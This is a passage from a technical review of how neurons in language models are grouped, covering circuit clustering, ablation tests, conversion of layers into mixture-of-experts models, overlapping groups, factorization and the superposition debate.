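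| Method | Pairs within groups with fully opposing effects | Unevenness of group sizes | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Average, negatives set to 0 | 1.3% | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Average, rescaled | 0.2% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| K-means on joined lists | 14.4% | 2.97 | −0.06 |
| Spectral clustering on joined lists | 20.2% | 3.81 | −0.17 |

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. With 16 groups it can't exceed about 3.9, so spectral clustering on the joined lists, at 3.81, put nearly all the neurons in one group. Its 20.2% is roughly the share of opposing pairs in the whole circuit. The harmonic mean's advantage over the rescaled average is tiny.

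The silhouette score compares a neuron's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, so all the values in the table indicate weak separation. It also can't show which method finds better groups, because it measures distance with the same input and output lists that formed the groups. Arora and colleagues didn't test input lists or output lists alone, so their results don't show whether requiring both kinds of similarity is better than requiring one.

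### Removing the groups for state capitals

The causal test used 64 groups. Arora and colleagues set one group at a time to zero and recorded the model's answers to three of the questions. For each question, the table gives the median probability of the correct answer across all the groups removed, then its probability after removing each of two groups. One responds to the word "capital" and promotes the names of capital cities, and the other is the group for the relevant state.

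| Correct answer | Median over all removed groups | Without the "capital" group | Without the state's own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 96.5% | Below 0.3% | 52.7% |
| Sacramento | 93.6% | Below 0.6% | 89.1% |
| Atlanta | 31.0% | Below 0.3% | 5.5% |

With the "capital" group removed, the model outputs the state instead of its capital, giving "Texas", "California" and "Georgia". For the third question, though, "Georgia" is usually the more likely output even with the group in place. This pattern would be expected if the group handles the step from a state to its capital. Removing the groups for individual states has less consistent effects. Removing the Texas group makes "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" plausible answers, while removing the California group has little effect.

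On the same Dallas question in Qwen3 32B, a larger model, removing the group labeled "Austin Dallas capital" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, while removing most other groups left it above 99%.

These experiments show that some of the groups are important, but not that *ADAG*'s criterion is especially good at finding them. All the neurons had already passed a threshold for their influence on the answer, so almost any way of dividing them should produce some groups that matter. A fair test would also remove random groups of the same size, or groups from k-means, but Arora and colleagues didn't do this. In another experiment, they showed that changing the activations of some groups makes the model more or less likely to give unsafe medical advice.

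Addition gave a weaker result. For 18 + 24, the researchers removed each group in the circuit and, in a separate test, doubled its activations. The model's top answer was still 42 every time, and the probability of 42 never fell below 70.3%. The model may add numbers by several overlapping shortcuts, so that removing one doesn't change the answer. Dividing the neurons into 256 groups may also have separated neurons that compensate for each other. Shilov and colleagues did find an eight-neuron group that passes their tests on a range of addition prompts. In one example, removing it changes the model's answer to 43 − 40 from "three" to "four".

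### Can activity group neurons once influence has selected them?

*ADAG* selects influential neurons before it compares them. Selecting neurons the same way but grouping them by activity would separate the effect of selection from the effect of grouping, which Shilov and colleagues' comparison does not do. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) did roughly this, but instead of neurons they used features from a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate a model's MLP layers with units that are rarely active. For each question, they started with the features that influence the answer. They then ran the model on a few related sentences, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and grouped the features by the words on which they were most active.

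Weakening the groups for one city, state and capital in Gemma-2-2B and strengthening those for another changed the model's output to the intended new capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps. Using random features from the same layers succeeded in 0.7%, and using sets of the most influential features, matched for total influence, succeeded in 4.2%. So among features that already influence the output, activity can identify groups with predictable effects.

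The influence-matched control is less demanding than it sounds. Many of the most influential features probably promote capitals in general, and strengthening those can't favor one city over another. Birardi and Paulo also searched for the best combination of groups and the best strength for each swap, although they ran a similar search for the controls. Success varied by topic, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names.

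Grouping by preferred inputs can work in this setting too. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe each influential feature, mainly from the texts that activate it most, and then sort the descriptions into groups. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, one group represented the state or country that the question leaves unnamed. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and strengthening it raised that probability.

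On addition problems, the same procedure produced groups with names like "plus sign" and "year digits". Only 12 of 1,885 group names described a step in the calculation, even though another model could usually identify a group's features from its description. A feature's preferred inputs show that it responds to a digit, but features that respond to the same digit can use it in different ways.

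## Which grouping best preserves performance when a network is split into experts?

One can test a grouping of neurons by running only a few groups at a time and measuring how well the model still works, which is nearly the reverse of removing one group to see what the model loses. Engineers do this to save computation. They divide the neurons of an MLP layer into groups, called experts, and add a router, a small function that picks the few experts that run for each token. If two groupings run the same number of neurons, the one that keeps accuracy higher is better, at least for this purpose.

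The split alone changes nothing. A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so running every expert gives the original output. If the router skips some experts, the output is off by

error = − Σ hᵢvᵢ, summed over the neurons i in the skipped experts

where hᵢ is a neuron's activation and vᵢ its list of outgoing weights. The error is small if, on each input, the neurons that contribute a lot sit in a few experts. This rewards grouping neurons that are active together. It gives no credit for pairing the two closing-parenthesis neurons from earlier, since an expert containing both would always run one of them for nothing.

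### Three ways to split the same layer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, split trained T5 language models into experts. T5 uses ReLUs, so most of its neurons output exactly zero on any given input. In T5-Large, which has 700 million parameters, the average input activates 2% to 2.5% of the neurons. The researchers used three methods to divide each layer's 4,096 neurons into 128 experts of 32 neurons.

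One method applies balanced k-means, which makes all clusters the same size, to the neurons' incoming weights. The idea is that neurons with similar weights will be active together. The co-activation graph measures this directly, by linking neurons n and m with a strength of

co-activation(n, m) = Σ hₙhₘ, summed over the inputs on which both are positive

A graph-partitioning algorithm then swaps neurons between equal-sized groups to reduce the total strength of the links between groups. The third method, a baseline, keeps the neurons in their existing order and cuts the layer into blocks of 32. Zhang and colleagues call this a random split, since the order has no meaning.

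The co-activation formula doesn't correct for chance, so it tends to give the strongest links to neurons that are active on almost every input. This is a flaw for interpretation, but it may help save computation because it groups those neurons into experts that the router can run every time.

The table shows accuracy with a trained router and 20% of the neurons running. SST-2 tests sentiment classification, MNLI tests judging whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE tests reading comprehension.

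| Split of T5-Large | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all neurons run) | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Incoming weights | 95.9% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Co-activation graph | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Random | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |

Both clustering methods beat the random split by 1.3 to 4 points. They perform about equally well, averaging 87.4% and 87.3%.

### How much depends on the router

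Zhang and colleagues call co-activation the best method overall, and the reason is in their results for other routers. These are the averages over the three tasks, where the full network scores 89.0%:

| How the router scores an expert | Random split | Incoming weights | Co-activation graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its actual total activation | 87.7% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| A small network's prediction of that total | 84.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% |
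| Match between the input and the expert's average weights | 74.3% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Match between the input and one randomly chosen neuron's weights | 43.8% | 49.6% | 69.5% |

The top row shows a nearly ideal choice of experts, which saves no computation because finding the actual totals requires running the whole layer. With this choice, even the random split loses only 1.3 points.

A rough calculation suggests why a random split loses little performance. If an input activates 2.5% of the 4,096 neurons, a random split would scatter those roughly 100 neurons over about 70 of the 128 experts. The router runs only about 26 experts, so it misses many of the active neurons, but it can pick the experts that hold the strongest ones, and apparently that is nearly enough. The test is also easy, because it runs about eight times as many neurons as are active. Running 5% of the neurons would probably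 separate the three splits more clearly.

On this test, a good grouping helps mostly by making routing easier. The bottom row is the most informative about the groups themselves. One neuron's weights are a fair guide to whether its whole co-activation group matters for an input, but in a random group they are little better than guessing, which would score about 36%.

In *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2023) kept MoEfication's clustering by weights, but trained the model to have fewer active neurons, trained the router to predict the size of each expert's output, and let the number of experts vary from token to token. Unlike total activation, output size accounts for the outgoing weights and for contributions that cancel.

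Both methods were tested on Gemma-2B, which answers 68.4% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ benchmark correctly. With 70% of the original computation, the new method kept 98.7% of that accuracy and MoEfication kept 92.2%. With 10% of the computation, the new method kept 90.9%, which is an accuracy of 62.2%. A model that always said "yes" would do equally well, because about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes". The results with more computation are more meaningful, and they show that the same way of grouping neurons can get quite different scores.

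### Grouping by activation pattern

Most newer language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the input:

activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g holds the gate weights, u the input weights, and Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU. These neurons' activations are rarely exactly zero, so "active" needs a new definition. In *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) mark the ten neurons in a layer with the largest absolute activations on each token. The neurons marked most often go into shared experts, which run on every token. Balanced k-means then clusters the rest by which tokens they were marked on. To score an expert, the router runs the neuron whose pattern of marks is closest to the cluster's center.

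They compared this with other groupings in Llama-2 7B, running 75% of each layer's neurons. All the models had a little further training. The scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25%.

| Grouping | With its own router | With Pei and colleagues' router |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights (MoEfication) | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Incoming weights (G-MoEfication, a version for models without ReLUs) | 36.4% | 39.2% |
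| Text domain (READ-ME) | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Activation pattern, plus shared experts | – | 44.0% |

Changing only the router adds 2 to 6 points. Changing the grouping as well adds another 5 to 7, which Pei and colleagues credit to both the clustering and the shared experts. But no row combines shared experts with clustering by weights, so the table can't separate the two. (They also write that MoEfication's weight-based split did better than its co-activation split. With a trained router the two tied, and with the cruder ones co-activation won.)

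The shared experts may matter more, because the distance measure makes rarely marked neurons look alike whether or not they are ever active together. The distance between two neurons' lists of marks is the number of tokens on which they differ (or its square root). Two neurons with five marks each and none in common differ on 10 tokens, while two neurons with 1,000 marks each, 900 of them shared, differ on 200. Most neurons must have few marks, because the researchers used about 16,000 tokens, which works out at an average of 15 marks per neuron, and the always-active neurons account for a large share of those marks.

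In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cluster neurons by the gate value alone, Swish(g · x), averaged over each of a few hundred example texts from many tasks. With this averaging, two neurons can look alike without ever being active on the same word, so the problem of common topics applies here too. Like Pei and colleagues, they put the most consistently active neurons in shared experts, but the size of the shared part varies by layer.

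On LLaMA3-8B, with 75% of the neurons running and no further training, *ExpertWeaver* averaged 60.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for Pei and colleagues' method and 72.8% for the full model. The 3.2-point gap between the methods can't be credited to the gate alone, because they also differ in their example texts, how they size the shared part, and how many experts they make. The texts alone can make a difference of about this size. In Qwen2.5-7B, using only a quarter of the tasks lowered *ExpertWeaver*'s average from 67.0% to 63.9%, and replacing them with general web text lowered it to 65.8%.

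Xia, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *MoE-Prism*, skip pairwise similarity altogether. They start with models that already have experts and divide each expert into four smaller ones, scoring a partition by what the router would have to throw away:

cost = Σ over tokens of the total absolute activation in the weakest sub-experts, the ones to skip

Suppose four neurons have activations of 10, 9, 1 and 0 on one token and 1, 0, 9 and 10 on another, and the router runs one of two sub-experts for each token. Grouping the first two neurons together and the last two together means the router skips a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. Grouping the first with the third and the second with the fourth raises that total to 9 + 10 = 19. The algorithm starts from groups with similar total activation and tries 100,000 random swaps, accepting some that increase the skipped activation early on to avoid getting stuck.

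This objective matches the practical problem better than any similarity score, although it ignores the outgoing weights. It can only help if a few neurons account for most of the activation on each token. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite's median expert, the most active quarter of neurons accounts for 67.9% of total activation. The figure would be about 52% if activations followed a bell curve centered on zero, so activity is more concentrated than that, but much less concentrated than in T5.

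### Gate, input or output weights?

None of these splits compares neurons by their outgoing weights. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does, but to shrink a model that already has experts. Its method, DERN, drops the least used experts and moves each of their neurons to the remaining expert that contains the most similar neuron, unless even that neuron is too different. It then merges similar neurons within each expert until the expert is back to its original size.

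One experiment tested several ways of measuring similarity when moving neurons in a version of Mixtral 8×7B with half its experts removed. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, with no retraining.

| Weights compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Input and output | 70.80 |
| Gate, input and output | 70.22 |
| Output weights left out | 70.24 |
| Input weights left out | 69.93 |

It isn't clear whether the last two versions include the gate weights. Zhou and colleagues conclude that input and output weights complement each other and that the gate may add noise. The evidence for this is weak, because all four scores are within a point of one another and one benchmark, HellaSwag, accounts for almost two-thirds of the winner's lead over the runner-up. The choice of neurons used to start the clustering mattered far more. Using random neurons instead of those with the largest gate weights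 cut a related average from 63.9 to 48.6.

The result is consistent with *ExpertWeaver*'s use of the gate. Splitting a layer requires knowing when neurons are active, which the gate largely determines. Two neurons being merged into one, however, need to compute the same thing, so it makes sense to compare their upstream inputs and downstream effects.

Merging whole experts is a separate problem, and outputs seem to be the better basis for grouping there. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) report in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* that an earlier method, HC-SMoE, did better when it grouped experts by the similarity of their outputs than when it grouped them by their weights or router scores.

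### What further training does to the comparison

Further training can repair a poor split, so it tends to shrink the differences between groupings. Zhang and colleagues retrained only the outgoing weights of their co-activation experts, which reduced the average performance loss over a wider set of language tasks from 1.5 points to 0.3. A near-ideal choice of experts without retraining did equally well.

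In Pei and colleagues' results, brief training also about halved the gap between two competing methods. Before any training, their version of Llama-2 7B scored 42.5% on MMLU, and one made with LLaMA-MoE-v2, an earlier conversion method, scored 30.3%. After training, the scores were 44.0% and 38.0%.

The effect was even larger when Kim and colleagues merged 16 experts into eight groups. Before retraining, the choice of grouping method changed the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by up to a factor of three, for instance from about 2,000 with one method to 6,300 with another. After they trained the merged models on 0.3 billion tokens to imitate the original, the perplexities were within 3 points of one another.

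The amount of training can matter more than the method. The original LLaMA-MoE (2024) was trained on 200 billion tokens after the split. When Pei and colleagues reimplemented it with about 4 million, it scored 49.4% on PIQA, about chance level for a test with two answer options. Zhao and colleagues list the fully trained LLaMA-MoE at 77.9% on the same test. A low score after brief training is therefore weak evidence of how well a method groups neurons.

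The advantage of a good split doesn't always disappear quickly, though. In Zhao and colleagues' own runs, a model split by ExpertWeaver still had a lower loss after 20 billion tokens of training than one using LLaMA-MoE's split.

### Good experts need not have a job

The random split is the most discouraging result for anyone hoping to find interpretable groups, because it preserves most of the performance with blocks that have no function a person could describe. With a trained router, running a fifth of these blocks of 32 arbitrary neurons keeps 95% of T5-Large's average accuracy. Clustering raises this to 98%, so only a few points depend on which neurons are grouped together. Clustering by weights and clustering by co-activation also score equally well, so we can't use the score to tell which is closer to the model's own way of dividing up its computation, if it has one.

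The methods also force all experts to be the same size, which suits the hardware, but there is no reason for functions to use equal numbers of neurons.

Some experts seem to specialize. In a T5-Small model with 64 experts per layer, Zhang and colleagues found that the router picked some experts for more than 80% of inputs and others for less than 10%. In the last encoder layer, the inputs sent to a rarely used expert resembled one another more than they resembled the inputs of other experts. Like the match between clusters and topics that Pochinkov and colleagues found, this is evidence that experts specialize by input, but not that each performs a particular computation. The shared experts, by contrast, seem general-purpose. When Pei and colleagues selected the always-active neurons separately on mathematics, science and code, any two selections overlapped by 80% to 86%.

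In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, fixed groups performed worse than individually chosen neurons. LLaMA3-8B averaged 68.2% when it kept only the half of each layer's neurons with the largest gate values on each token. *ExpertWeaver*'s experts averaged 60.4%, even with three-quarters of the neurons running. Part of the gap arises because the router has to estimate what the individual gates show exactly. The rest suggests that neurons matter in different combinations on different tokens, which no fixed grouping can accommodate.

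## What if a neuron belongs to several groups?

Some neurons work with different sets of other neurons in different contexts, but a partition puts each neuron in only one group. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Gemma 3 4B that is active on "red" but also on "transparent", "visibility" and "display". If it helps with colors in some texts and with visibility in others, it belongs in two groups.

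A simplified example has two color neurons (R1 and R2), two transparency neurons (T1 and T2), and a neuron S that serves both functions. These are their activations on four words:

| Neuron | "red" | "transparent" | "bread" | "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T1, T2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

S behaves exactly like the color neurons on "red" and exactly like the transparency neurons on "transparent". Averaging over all four words hides this. S has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the other neurons, while R1 and R2 have a correlation of 1 with each other, as do T1 and T2. If we set negative correlations to 0, the modularity score Q is 0.20 when S joins the color neurons, 0.20 when it joins the transparency neurons, and 0.12 when it forms its own group. The two best partitions are tied, and each leaves S out of one of the groups it belongs to.

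Changing the mix of texts can break the tie. If 20% of the words are "red" and 10% are "transparent", S's correlation with the color neurons rises to 0.76 and its correlation with the transparency neurons falls to 0.51. S then joins the color neurons, although the network hasn't changed.

Assigning S only to the color group also distorts causal tests. Removing R1, R2 and S would damage the handling of "transparent" too, so the color group would look less specific than it is. The transparency group would look insufficient because it lacks S.

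### Overlapping groups and several resolutions

The most direct remedy is to let groups overlap, so that S appears in both. Soft clustering instead gives each neuron a membership weight for every group, such as 0.5 and 0.5. Neurons no longer have to be assigned to a single group, but the weights still come from similarities averaged over all inputs, so they don't show which group S belongs with on a given input. If the weights must add up to 1, a neuron with a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the four others could also get 0.5 and 0.5.

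Another option is to make several partitions, some coarse and some fine, and pool their groups. Shilov and colleagues did this with neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Their algorithm subtracts a threshold from each pair's score, so a higher threshold gives smaller groups. They tried 14 thresholds from 0.25 to 2,048 and checked every combination. For each number of thresholds combined, the table shows the combination with the highest share of held-out prompts on which at least one group passes the causal tests.

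| Thresholds pooled | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128, 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256, 512 | 9.03% |
| 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 9.66% |
| 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.13% |
| 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.28% |
| All 14 | 10.37% |

Pooling six partitions explains almost twice as many prompts as the best single partition, and adding the other eight explains almost no more. Choosing partitions using the prompts that built the groups gives the same six, so the choice isn't specific to the test prompts.

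The improvement doesn't show how many neurons serve several functions. Different functions may involve groups of different sizes, and no single threshold would find them all. Pooling also gives the method more groups to test, and some of the extra ones will pass by luck, as some of the shuffled groups did.

Pooling also doesn't guarantee the right overlaps. If we apply the same scoring rule to the correlations in the five-neuron example, a threshold below 0.19 puts all five neurons together. Between 0.19 and 0.58, S joins one of the two pairs, and above 0.58 it is alone. No threshold puts S in both pairs. Pooling would find both correct groups only if the algorithm happened to break the tie differently at different thresholds. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that each of their partitions can misplace shared neurons and suggest a method with overlapping groups as a next step.

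### Splitting a neuron's activations into contexts

A researcher can also separate the contexts before comparing neurons. When the word "transparent" is absent, S has the same activations as R1 and R2, and their correlation is 1. When "red" is absent, S matches T1 and T2 instead. The researcher could then treat S as two units, one for each context, and use an ordinary partition.

Real contexts aren't labeled, so researchers have to find them. Shabalin and Piotrowski took up to 4,096 of a neuron's strongest activations from a million tokens of text. For each one, they listed the activations of the other neurons in the layer, leaving out the eight that are active most often. They then used k-means to sort these lists into 16 clusters. Two of the neuron's activations fall in the same cluster if similar sets of other neurons were active at the time.

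They also formed clusters with transcoders, the learned imitations of MLP layers described earlier. For each neuron, they took the transcoder features whose directions lie closest to the neuron's and assigned each occurrence to the most active of these features. Two of the transcoders were trained to encourage this kind of split. In one, a feature can be active only when its assigned neuron is among the layer's most active. The other learns features that resemble combinations of four neurons.

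The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the clusters were distinct for 50 randomly chosen neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In the first test, Claude saw ten texts from each of two clusters of the same neuron and had to say which cluster an extra text came from. In the second, it saw texts that strongly activate the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster, which tests whether a few partner neurons are enough to identify a context. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

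| How the clusters were formed | Judged from the cluster's own texts | Judged from partner neurons' texts |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary transcoder | 93.7% | 73.1% |
| Transcoder with features resembling four neurons | 92.7% | 65.7% |
| Transcoder with features tied to single neurons | 91.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemma Scope, a public transcoder (sparser version) | 87.0% | 69.4% |

The simple baselines did as well as the specialized methods on the first test and better on the second. K-means and the ordinary transcoder scored within the margin of error of each other on both tests. K-means probably has an advantage on the second test because it used the other neurons' activations to form its clusters.

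The researchers chose the number 16, so high accuracy doesn't show that a neuron has 16 functions. The clusters for a neuron that detects dogs might divide neatly by breed. The judge could tell those clusters apart, although the neuron may do the same thing in all of them.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, instead cluster the subcircuits that a neuron takes part in. They call these clusters modes, and distinguish neurons with one mode, mostly one, or several. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Clustering subcircuits comes closer to describing what the neuron does, because a subcircuit shows how the neuron works with others, and the same subcircuit can appear in different texts.

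### Factorizing the activations

Factorization finds groups and contexts at the same time. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, put a layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature and lists how strongly each neuron takes part in it. Each column of Y gives the amount of each feature present on one token. Z can have negative entries but Y can't, so the method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. Because Y has no negative entries, the method can only add features together. Ordinary nonnegative factorization wouldn't suit most language models, because their neurons often have negative activations.

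With the neurons in the order R1, R2, T1, T2, S, two features reproduce the example exactly:

color = (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), present in the amounts (1, 0, 0, 0)

transparency = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), present in the amounts (0, 1, 0, 0)

S belongs fully to both features, and the amounts show where each feature is present. A partition could not represent this, because it puts each neuron in only one group.

Another answer is also exact. If we change the transparency feature to (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 1, 0.5) and say that "transparent" also contains half a unit of the color feature, the product is still the same table. Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest entries of each feature and set the others to zero, which favors the first solution because its features involve fewer neurons.

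They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, with 100 to 400 features per layer. A language model described each feature from the texts where it was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the features matched the activations on the fitting sentences better than those on the neutral ones. The method did about as well as public sparse autoencoders trained on the layers' outputs, and better than autoencoders trained on the same data with the same number of features.

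In the steering test, the researchers strengthened one feature at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions and kept the best result for each feature. The factorized features steered the text toward their concepts better than the public autoencoders' features did. They also beat a supervised method that uses the difference between the model's average internal states with and without a concept.

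Shafran and colleagues also found direct evidence that features share neurons. The features for different weekdays have a core set of neurons in common, and each feature also has neurons that promote or suppress its particular day. Factorizing the features again combined narrow ones, such as JavaScript and Python, into a broader one for programming.

Factorization still relies on co-activation, so a common topic can produce a feature just as it can produce a group. The researcher also has to choose the number of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that large-scale systematic comparisons between factorization and sparse autoencoders remain limited.

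### Are neurons the right units?

Instead of letting neurons join several groups, one can replace them with learned features and group those, as Birardi and Paulo did with transcoder features. The usual argument for this is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If so, each neuron is an arbitrary mixture of features, and clustering neurons can't separate the features.

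Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, lists three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, one neuron could carry the sum of two features and another the difference, so both neurons would respond to both features.

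Shabalin and Piotrowski provide evidence for both sides. They looked for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right pair 75.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the best neuron. Transcoder features also stayed easier to interpret than neurons when the judge's examples included weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. For the color example, one transcoder had features that were most active only on "red". One of these was roughly a weighted sum of four neurons, with the largest weights on the neuron for both "red" and "transparent" and on a general color neuron.

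But many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, about 37% of the features closely match a single neuron in both what activates them and what they write to the output. These features account for 83% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 4B, the figures are 9% and 64%. The matching features also account for nearly all of the similarity between how the transcoder's output and the original layer's output respond to small changes in the input.

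The remaining features may partly be accidents of training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and about half of those were copies of neurons. This result depends on the type of transcoder. With another type and 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, and at most 13,000 of those could be copies of neurons. The other recurring features are good candidates for real structure that single neurons don't capture, but the paper doesn't explain them.

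Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons understated how well neurons perform because they often used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output, after the outgoing weights have mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the sets of units needed for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller. Adding a better attribution method made neurons perform as well as sparse autoencoder features. Learned features also have drawbacks, since they reproduce the model imperfectly and one concept may split into several features.

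In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that superposition was mostly a misreading. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of V shapes. On this view, a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, one language-model neuron responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

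These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. An older project of Cammarata's interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure and the new 90% aren't directly comparable. Cammarata now estimates, from a sample of 500 neurons, that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning.

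The share of neurons that belong to several groups probably also varies between models. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than in ordinary models, and that the difference grows as the model uses fewer of its experts at a time. Putting each neuron in only one group should therefore misplace fewer neurons in mixture-of-experts models.

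The number of groups a neuron belongs to can also depend on whether we cluster by inputs or by effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron belongs with two unrelated sets of neurons by its inputs but only one by its effect. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, which is a problem for a partition because it puts each neuron in only one group.

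Even a neuron with a single clear meaning can belong to several groups. The core weekday neurons that Shafran and colleagues found may represent only "day of the week", yet the model uses them for Monday and for Tuesday. A partition with a separate group for each day would have to put them in one day's group and leave them out of the other six.
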